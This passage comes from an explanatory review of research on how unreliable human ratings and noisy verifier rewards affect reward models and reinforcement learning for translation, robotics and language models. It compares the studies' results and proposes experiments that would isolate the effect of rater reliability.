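| Clean scores for the 800, as pairs | – | −0.13 | 27.8 |
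| Clean scores for the 800, singly | – | −0.26 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited clean scores, no reward model | – | – | 32.5 |

Ratings of 800 translations raised BLEU by 1.1 points, while 148,000 ratings from shoppers produced no improvement. Two other automatic measures of translation quality showed the same pattern.

### Did reliability make the difference?

In Kreutzer and colleagues' interpretation, the standardized five-point ratings were more reliable than the pairwise comparisons, so they produced a more accurate reward model, which in turn produced a better translation system. The dissertation calls reliability a "catalyst" for learning from human feedback.

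The two sets of ratings barely differed in reliability, with alphas of 0.28 and 0.24, yet the reward model trained on five-point ratings correlated much more strongly with the error rate. The ratings also came from different students, in different formats, and the reward models learned from them with different formulas. Any of these differences could have mattered more than reliability.

No raters produced the clean scores, so comparing them with the students' ratings tests whether disagreement was holding the system back. If it was, clean scores for the same 800 translations should have produced much better results. They gave 28.2 BLEU when used singly, compared with 28.1 for the students' ratings, and both gave 27.8 when used as pairs. The gap between the two formats was therefore at least as large without rater disagreement, which suggests that reliability wasn't its main cause.

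This check is imperfect for the pairs because the formula the researchers used to turn two clean scores into a preference made most preferences weak. For example, a translation that scored 0.2 points higher than the other on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as preferred only 55% of the time. Weak preferences may have made the clean pairs harder to learn from. Kreutzer also points out that a reward model has to infer the quality of two translations from each preference, whereas a five-point rating directly describes the quality of one.

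Filtering was the only step that changed the reliability of the students' ratings without changing their format, and the BLEU score did not change. On their poster, Kreutzer and colleagues credit the filtered five-point ratings with the best gains in translation, but the BLEU scores printed there are 28.1 with and without filtering. In the paper, they attribute this to filtering having barely improved the reward model. The model's correlation with the error rate went from −0.22 to −0.23, a change that could easily be chance.

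The Spearman–Brown formula may explain why filtering did so little. The reward model learned from average ratings, and removing students leaves fewer ratings to average. Averages from 16 students with an alpha of 0.28 have a reliability of about 0.86, while averages from eight students with an alpha of 0.51 have a reliability of about 0.89. Filtering therefore nearly doubled alpha but barely changed the reliability of the averages. For the pairs, the same calculation gives about 0.81 for all 14 students and 0.76 for the five most consistent, so filtering may have made the averages slightly less reliable.

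The unchanged BLEU score is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter, because the experiment never compared reliable averages with very unreliable ones. The experiment does illustrate why Wong and Paritosh want researchers to report the reliability of averages as well as of single ratings.

### What else could explain the gain

The amount of feedback seems to have limited the system far more than disagreement did. Clean scores raised BLEU to 28.2 when a reward model generalized from 800 translations, and to 32.5 when a program scored every output. The difference was 4.3 points, compared with 0.1 between the clean scores and the students' ratings. Part of the 4.3 points may come from removing the reward model, which makes mistakes on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

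It is also unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings. A neural network can easily memorize 800 examples, so the researchers added about 90,000 translations of other texts, each with a score computed from its reference translation. About 80% of the reward model's training batches came from this extra material. Kreutzer explains that the added scores also kept the reward model in line with BLEU, which had been a problem with the shoppers' stars. The added scores alone might have produced some of the improvement, but the study doesn't report results for a reward model trained only on them. It also doesn't report a run with shuffled ratings, which was the most informative test in the shopping experiment.

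Shuffling matters because reinforcement learning can raise BLEU even when the reward contains no information. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72. They argue that a positive reward makes whatever the system produces more probable. Since the system mostly produces words that are already probable, training makes those words even more probable, and that alone can improve BLEU a little.

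This effect probably doesn't account for the whole gain in the student experiment. The training there subtracted the average reward from each score, so a constant reward would have given the system nothing to learn from. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant in a similar way, their system stopped learning. The gain also depended on the reward, with the system reaching 27.8 BLEU with pairs and 32.5 with unlimited clean scores. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later found that gains in BLEU need not come from increased confidence and that the choice of reward matters, particularly when adapting a system to a new kind of text, as in the student experiment. Still, a comparison with shuffled ratings would have shown how much the students' judgements contributed.

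### Why the students succeeded where the shoppers failed

Kreutzer attributes the different outcomes mainly to control over the raters and the translations, which reduced noise. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in many ways. The students knew they were judging translations and saw full sentences, while the shoppers saw strings of keywords next to a picture and a price. The students' reward model also used the 90,000 added scores.

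The number of ratings per translation may have been just as important. One student's rating was not very reliable, but the average of 16 ratings with an alpha of 0.23 has a reliability of about 0.83. The experiment would have looked much less promising if each translation had received only one rating, as most of the product titles did. Averaging would have helped the shoppers' ratings too, unless the shoppers were consistently rating the products rather than the translations.

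Kreutzer's dissertation is more cautious than the word "catalyst" suggests. It reports evidence that more reliable feedback can lead to larger improvements, but concludes that the general relationship "remains open". It cites earlier work by Aziz and colleagues, who found that quality scores were useful for a later task despite low reliability, and warns that reliable ratings may still be inaccurate and mislead the system.

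Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) return to the problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, an overview of how language systems might learn from their users. They use the shopping experiment as an example of feedback too noisy for a system to learn from at all. They also observe that researchers had begun to train summarization and language models on pairwise preferences without checking how reliable those preferences were.

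The overview makes the case against pairs look stronger than the original results do. It reports that five-point ratings were more reliable than pairs, with an alpha of 0.51 against 0.39, but those figures come after filtering removed half of one group and nearly two thirds of the other. Before any adjustment, alpha was 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for pairs. The overview also says that the 0.39 came from removing disputed translations, but the original study got it by removing inconsistent students.

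Kreutzer and colleagues recommend first training a reward model, then using it to give the system unlimited feedback. They expect that the reward model might smooth out some of the noise in users' ratings but might also introduce its own bias. They write that neither effect had yet been quantified.

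## Later tests of whether more consistent raters train better systems

In a simulated movement task, a program can compute the true reward, which developers of chatbots and translation systems usually lack. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Online workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better attempt, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. For comparison, a program labelled pairs by checking which attempt scored higher on the built-in reward.

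The table shows results after one round of ratings, when every version of the figure had learned from the same pool of 200 pairs. A performance of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the built-in reward.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels that matched the program's | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Performance, program's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Performance, crowd labels, 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
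| Performance, crowd labels, 100 pairs with most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Performance, crowd labels, 100 pairs with least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

On running, the crowd and the program often gave different labels, but the figures trained on each set performed about equally well. On standing and walking, the crowd's labels worked better. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's ties helped, because the program never called a tie and so turned tiny differences in score into firm preferences.

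The workers agreed poorly in this round, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.1. But each label was the majority of 50 votes. If one vote has a reliability of 0.1, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.85 for the average of 50. This figure is rough because a majority vote isn't quite an average, but the labels were probably much more reliable than individual votes.

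By the tenth and last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, but the figures trained on crowd labels had begun to fall behind those trained on the program's labels. After that round, performance at standing averaged 0.61 with crowd labels and 0.96 with the program's. The videos had also changed by then, so these results don't show that agreement did harm. The figures were now close to the target behaviour, and raters can agree on which attempt looks better without seeing the differences that affect the score.

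Training only on the pairs with the most agreement gave clearly worse results than training on random pairs for standing and walking, and about the same results for running. Every set contained 100 pairs, so the difference wasn't due to having less data. The most likely reason is that people agree most when one attempt is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on obvious cases learns little about close ones. Training only on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task, so close cases alone also worked poorly.

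### What filtering changes besides agreement

Developers who want cleaner ratings can drop inconsistent raters, drop contested items or correct labels that look wrong. Researchers often call all three "cleaning", but they have different side effects.

| | Amount of data | Difficulty of items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping inconsistent raters | Fewer ratings per item | Unchanged if every item keeps a rating | Loses those raters' views |
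| Dropping contested items | Fewer items | Easier | Loses close calls and the topics where they are common |
| Correcting labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but adds the corrector's own errors |

Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs are clear, with 95% of their labels correct, and the other 400 are contested, with 65% correct. Dropping the contested pairs raises the proportion of correct labels from 83% to 95% and also raises agreement. But the remaining labels are unchanged, and the system has lost 400 examples, most of which were labeled correctly. If it then performs no better, the harm from having fewer and easier examples may have offset the benefit of fewer errors. In the translation study, dropping inconsistent students nearly doubled alpha without raising BLEU, but it also left fewer ratings to average.

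### Keeping or removing disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot answers, with about three people per answer. Alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups they examined. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the system directly to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. An AI judge then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

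| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

The version that kept only answers on which all raters agreed did worst. But raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so this version would have had only about 260 left, whereas keeping every rating would have given 5,475 examples. The main text includes no step to equalize the sizes of the datasets, so the amount of data could explain much of the gap in performance.

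Comparing the average rating with one person's rating is more informative, because both give each answer a single label. If one rating has a reliability of 0.38, the average of three has about 0.65. Training on averages also reduced toxicity more, by 0.229 compared with 0.146 for single ratings. This is some of the best evidence that reliability helps when the items stay the same. But a majority vote, which also draws on about three ratings, did little better than a single rating. An average reflects how far apart the ratings were, which a vote discards, and this may explain part of its advantage. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information.

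Two equally reliable groups of raters produced different results. Men and women each had an alpha of 0.38 for toxicity and contributed the same number of ratings, but models trained on the women's ratings produced answers that were 0.035 less toxic. The women had rated the same answers as more toxic than the men had, and agreement within each group doesn't measure that difference.

### Disagreement is a poor guide to mistakes

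The case for dropping contested items is weaker if raters usually disagree for reasons other than mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined the causes of disagreement in Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of preferences between chatbot answers. Three annotators judged 160 pairs again and explained their choices. The researchers attributed only 2% of the low-agreement cases to mislabelling, compared with 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good or bad, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions with subjective answers, such as travel recommendations.

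Mistakes were common in a different group of pairs, where eight reward models all contradicted the original label. Of the pairs where most of the new annotators also disagreed with that label, the researchers classed 64% as mistakes. A filter that removes pairs on which people disagree could therefore miss many wrong labels.

Yeh and colleagues' own cleaning method reversed the labels that all eight reward models contradicted. It removed harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three of the models supported the label, and kept the rest, including subjective cases. In 100 comparisons scored by an AI judge, a language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 against one trained on the original data. Because ties count in its favour, two equally good models would each be expected to score above 50% if some comparisons were tied.

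*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four collections of preferences, some with labels from AI models. The most dependable method removed a comparison if most of six reward models contradicted its label. It raised the trained system's average score in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and the four collections, and in 11 of 16 combinations with four other base models. A separate reward model produced the scores, so some of the gain may reflect tendencies that reward models share.

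Removing suspect comparisons generally worked better than reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal. Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged comparisons from another collection and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Reversing a label can't fix a poor prompt, so removal may have helped by getting rid of poor prompts rather than unreliable ratings.

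Other results also suggest that wrong labels were not the whole problem. On the safety collection, removing only the comparisons that all six reward models contradicted cut the score to 3.3, although those labels should have been the most likely to be wrong. Yeh and Li also used a method that let them choose how much to remove, and the best average score came from removing 10% of one collection, 20% of another, 30% of a third and 40% of the last.

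### Giving more weight to reliable raters

A developer can also keep every rater but give some more weight than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tried this on MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. Their algorithm infers the most likely true preference for each pair and estimates how often each rater matches the inferred preferences. It then infers the preferences again, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. It removes ties from the training data and gives more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable raters agree.

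The researchers compared their method with ordinary training 36 times, across two collections, two language models, three training methods and three measures of success. Their method scored higher in 32 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, a training method that was sometimes unstable. On one collection, ordinary SimPO cut a model's win rate against a reference system from 31.6% to 12.3%, while the new method cut it less, to 25.6%. With DPO on MultiPref, a Llama model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. A Qwen model's rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, which wasn't significant.

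Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on the Llama model. Weighting pairs by agreement, without the new labels, gave an adjusted win rate of 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary training. The new labels without the weighting gave 37.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the inferred labels, but these also changed which pairs were used for training. They raised the proportion of ties from 12% to 29%, which reduced the training set from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting labels and how much from dropping contested pairs.

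Giving contested pairs too little weight removed the benefit. In the standard version, an evenly split pair kept more than half the weight of a unanimous one. When the researchers let its weight fall to zero, the adjusted win rate was 35.5%, no better than ordinary training. That version also gave the data less weight overall, so weaker training may partly explain the result.

Huang and colleagues' other collection, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each rating, so they treated all the first-listed ratings as one rater's, all the second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. The gains on HelpSteer2 therefore can't be evidence that the method identified unreliable people.

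*RE-PO* (2025) also estimates the reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters, but it keeps every comparison. If the rater's record and the language model's prediction suggest that a label is wrong, training pushes the model towards the opposite preference. The adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. On data without information about raters, the method treated every label as coming from one rater. The gain was then similar for Llama (40.8% to 44.1%) and larger for Mistral (28.5% to 35.5%), so knowing which raters were reliable may have contributed little.

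*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) offers a simpler test of corrected labels. It compares people's choices with scores from a model on about 5,200 samples, and the two agreed on 68%. On the samples where they disagreed, training on the model's choices produced a better system than training on people's. The samples were the same, so neither quantity nor difficulty can explain the difference. But the model's choices could have been better labels without being more reliable.

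### Changing the raters instead of the data

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained the raters instead of filtering. People compared pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers taught one group to choose the path that collected more points and another to choose the path with less "regret", meaning the points lost compared with the best possible decisions. A control group learned neither rule. Each group had ten people, assigned at random, and all three groups judged the same pairs.

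Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the taught rule better. The regret group's ratings produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did when the learning algorithm also assumed the regret rule. The points group's ratings produced comparatively poor policies. People who follow the same rule should usually agree more, though following a rule isn't the same as agreeing with other raters. The experiment shows that ratings of identical items can fit a rule better without producing a better policy.

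Better tools can also help raters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of chatbot answers with different amounts of help. The reward model's score improved most, by 3.2 points, when annotators could use search engines and advanced AI models. This approach discards no data, but the tools could have made the annotators more accurate, more consistent or both.

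### An experiment that would isolate reliability

A trained system's performance is a poor measure of any one rater's work. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, it depends on everybody's ratings, can be measured only late and is noisy. A clean test would therefore compare systems trained on whole sets of ratings that differ only in reliability.

Metcalf and colleagues' data would suit such a test, because each pair has 50 votes and the simulator supplies a true reward. A researcher could label the same 100 pairs three times, using one vote, the majority of five votes and the majority of all 50, with voters chosen at random. If a single vote has a reliability of 0.1, the three sets of labels would have reliabilities of roughly 0.1, 0.36 and 0.85. The items, the instructions, the crowd and any error the crowd shares would stay the same. The researcher would then train a reward model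 and a policy on each set and measure performance with the true reward. Another set with shuffled labels would show how much performance improves without any information from raters.

Each condition would need many runs, with new voters for each run. If performance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.14, detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 31 runs per condition. Finding no difference in only a few runs would be weak evidence that the conditions perform equally well.

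This test would measure the value of reducing random error by adding votes. To find out whether more consistent *people* train better systems, a researcher would need random assignment, as in the delivery task. One group of raters would be trained in how to judge, and both groups would rate the same items in equal numbers. The researcher should measure agreement on separate items, because raters selected for high agreement on one set will have been partly lucky and will agree less on the next. The researcher would also need an outside standard, since training raters to follow the same rule can lead them to make the same error.

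Developers with a fixed budget must also choose between rating more answers and collecting more ratings per answer. If they collect ten ratings per answer instead of one, they can rate only a tenth as many answers, so a test of that choice should hold the total number of ratings constant and let the number of answers vary.

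## Why ratings with random errors can still teach

A rater who misjudges three answers in ten may still help a system learn. If the mistakes are random, the rater rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, and with enough ratings the system can learn from that difference.

### A weaker push in the same direction

Suppose every output is either right, with a true reward of 1, or wrong, with a true reward of 0. A rater or verifier flips each reward with probability ε, whatever the output looks like. A right output then receives the reward with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one with probability ε, so

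expected observed reward = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true reward

Training depends only on how each reward compares with the average, so the constant ε drops out:

expected (observed reward − average) = (1 − 2ε) × (true reward − average true reward)

The expected update is therefore 1 − 2ε times the update that perfect ratings would give. If 30% of the ratings are flipped, the expected update still points in the right direction, at 40% of its full size. It is zero when 50% are flipped and points in the wrong direction above that.

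Flips also make individual updates less precise. For example, to learn whether written working helps, training has to compare how often outputs with and without it earn the reward. If about half of all outputs are right, flips leave rewards varying about as much as before, but they multiply the difference in average reward between the two kinds of output by 1 − 2ε. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so equal precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many ratings.

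| Flip rate | Strength of expected update | Kappa between two such raters | Ratings needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 times |

When all errors are random and two raters independently flip the correct rating with probability ε, their kappa is (1 − 2ε)², and it takes 1/kappa of their ratings to match one perfect rating. Raters with a kappa of 0.16 would fall below every conventional threshold for reliability, but about six of their ratings are worth one perfect rating.

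Random errors increase the number of ratings needed by more when right outputs are rare. If only 10% of outputs are right, flipping 30% of ratings at random sends nearly four fifths of the rewards to wrong outputs, and matching the precision of error-free ratings takes about 16 times as many ratings instead of six.

Systems usually learn from human ratings through a reward model, and similar reasoning applies there. If 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, flipping 30% of their choices at random reduces that to 66%. A reward model trained on many such choices still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin.

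A model can learn from ratings with random errors only if it doesn't memorize individual ratings. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, trained small neural networks on tables of data in which 40% of the labels were randomly wrong. As training went on, the networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the gap between their accuracy on the training labels and their accuracy on new data widened.

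### When false positives and false negatives differ

Verifiers seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. A right output receives the reward with probability 1 − false negative rate, and a wrong output with probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these two probabilities takes the place of 1 − 2ε:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. A verifier that rewards 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A verifier that rejects everything has a J of 0, although it is 95% accurate if 5% of the outputs are right. When J is below zero, the verifier rewards wrong outputs more often than right ones, so training makes the system worse.

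Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version of their model, the proportion *p* of wrong answers changes at the rate

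−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only J can change the sign. The model therefore predicts that any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, that accuracy doesn't systematically change when J is zero, and that it falls to zero when J is negative. Random errors would affect the speed of learning but not where it ends.

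Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates and ran each condition five times.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | New problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
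| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the prediction. The prediction about the endpoint remains untested, because the systems trained on noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Over those steps, random errors both slowed learning and lowered accuracy.

At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be because GRPO divides by the variability of the rewards. Most answers were wrong at first, so a high false positive rate made the rewards much more variable. With 87% of answers wrong, the formula predicts a push more than twice as strong with the false negatives as with the false positives. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their prediction that progress late in training is faster without false negatives, but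 that prediction implies the opposite result.

### More ratings per answer or more answers

A developer who can afford 3,000 ratings could collect one for each of 3,000 answers or three for each of 1,000. If 30% of ratings are flipped at random, the majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, so the second plan gives more accurate labels. But the 3,000 single ratings are worth about 480 perfect ones, while the 1,000 majority votes are worth about 320. Averaging the three ratings raises that 320 only to about 360.

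Another rating of the same answer reduces only the raters' error. A rating of a new answer does that too, and also makes the sample of answers more representative. If new answers cost nothing, it is therefore best to rate each answer once. If an answer costs as much as *c* ratings, the best number of ratings per answer is about

√(*c* × (1 − *r*) / *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. With a reliability of 0.16, that is about two ratings when an answer costs as much as one rating and about seven when it costs as much as ten. With a reliability of 0.64, even the expensive answer needs only two or three.

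Using more raters per answer also makes sense when no more answers are available, or when the model would otherwise memorize individual mistakes. A test set needs several raters per answer because each label affects the measured score. Some answers need at least two ratings so that a developer can measure agreement.

### Learning from heavily corrupted rewards

Researchers tested this idea on translation systems before applying it to mathematics and code. In 2017 Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber trained translation systems on simulated human ratings. They made the ratings coarse, variable and skewed to imitate real raters, and found that their algorithm could still learn from them.

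Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested much noisier rewards in mathematics. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 57,000 problems and reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the model scored about 5% before training and peaked at 75.9% with accurate rewards. It still peaked at 72.0% when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. When they were reversed on 50%, the rewards contained no information and training failed.

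The published results cover the first 150 steps, with at most 128 questions per step. The model therefore saw no more than 19,200 of the 57,000 problems and had little chance to memorize a wrong reward.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained another Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and scored each program by the proportion of unit tests it passed. When they reversed the rewards of whole groups of answers, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without errors at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At a flip rate of 40%, the score dropped substantially.

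The researchers left part of the reward uncorrupted. A response without a properly marked block of code lost a quarter of a point whether or not they flipped the test results, so the model could learn the required format even when they flipped 50% of the results.

### Flipping one answer or the whole group

Lv and colleagues reversed all the answers to a question together because they thought that flipping single answers would only slow learning. They reported no test of this, and Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that flipping single answers does more harm than flipping whole groups. Their Qwen model finished at 88.4 without errors. At a flip rate of 10%, it finished at 88.3 when whole groups flipped, 86.3 when individual answers did, and 85.2 when individual test results did. A second model, GLM4, lost 4.9 points when individual answers flipped and none when whole groups did. Most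 of these conditions had only one or two runs.

GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all get a reward of 0, so none is above average and the group has no effect. Flipping all eight rewards to 1 also has no effect. But if only one reward flips, dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives that answer a push of 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. At a 10% flip rate, at least one of the eight rewards flips in 57% of groups. These errors favour no particular kind of answer, but they add large random updates where there should be none.

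Plesner and colleagues show that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, flipping every rating in the group exactly reverses the update. If this happens with probability ε, the average update is 1 − 2ε times the update from error-free ratings, even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This isn't guaranteed when ratings flip individually, because those flips also change the standard deviation.

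### Training setups that make random errors costlier

Rad and colleagues' optimistic prediction about the endpoint assumes that nothing but the reward moves the system. Many developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model, known as a KL penalty, to keep the system from degenerating. In a simple version of training with this penalty, the system settles where

final odds of a right answer = starting odds × e^(J/β)

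and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of answers are right at the start, and perfect rewards would multiply the odds by 20. The system then ends up right 83% of the time. With 30% flips, J is 0.4 and the system stops at 45%, however long training continues. The penalty has stayed the same while the reward's pull has weakened. Reducing β to 40% of its value would restore the original endpoint.

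*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO, showing that random errors strictly reduce final accuracy when the penalty is fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* showed losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those experiments did not use clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a probability. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

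Another remedy is to correct the rewards. If the error rates are known, (observed reward − false positive rate) / J equals the true reward on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use this kind of correction, as does *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The correction restores the strength of the update but magnifies the random variation by the same factor, so it doesn't replace the missing ratings.

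The starting model matters too. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, its MATH-500 score fell to zero at 30% flips. J is 0.4 at that rate, which should only slow learning. They attribute this result to Llama's weaker reasoning, and the theory makes that plausible for two reasons. First, flips do more harm when right answers are rare. Second, the formula for J describes only the average update, while individual updates also push the model in random directions. If those pushes destroy its ability to produce right answers, training can't restore it because there are no right answers left to reward.

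### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict Lv and Plesner. They argue that real verifiers apply fixed rules, so random flips are a poor model of their errors. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys earlier researchers had replaced with wrong answers from the same model.

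Zhu and Kang first had to make sure that the wrong answers were wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were right. After checking the rest with a stronger model, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required box. The average score across the benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were.

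A 10% error rate means different things in these experiments. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, every question had a 10% chance of a reversed reward each time it came up, so J was 0.8 for every question. In Zhu and Kang's, J was 1 for 90% of the questions. The other 10% had a wrong answer in the key, so right answers never earned the reward, that wrong answer always did, and J was zero or below. More passes through the data couldn't correct these errors, because the key stayed the same.

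The wrong keys were also answers the model already tended to give. It earned 149% more reward on them than on correct keys, mostly for repeating its own mistakes. A correction for random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

People make lasting errors of this kind too. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals.

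Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides disagree mostly because they studied different errors, which seems right. The gap is also smaller than the papers' titles suggest. At 10% errors, Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points would fit within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. But the losses with a KL penalty occurred with the same random flips that other studies found harmless, so the training setup is the more likely cause of those losses.

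For human raters, the comparison suggests that a slip does much less damage than a fixed misunderstanding, although these experiments used automatic checks.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so J was zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

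Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a choice. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, a choice at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped it with mathematics.

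A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, though it makes the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. Other researchers they cite found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. The cause remains unsettled. Zhu and Kang's discovery of right answers among the supposedly wrong ones can't explain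 the gains from random rewards, because random rewards don't use an answer key.

Whatever the cause, random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones in this case. A gain after training therefore doesn't show that the feedback contained useful information, as the constant-reward result in translation already suggested. To check whether it did, a developer needs a comparison run trained with shuffled or random rewards, with both runs ideally evaluated on a test newer than the model.

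Lv and colleagues' experiment in effect included such a run. Their model failed to learn at 50% flips, so its large gain at 40% must have depended on the information that remained. But the model may not have needed much information. In another run, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". The score peaked at 70.2% before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. The peak was only 5.6 points higher when the answers were checked accurately, and 40% flips removed 3.8 of those points.

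## Why errors that raters share do not average out

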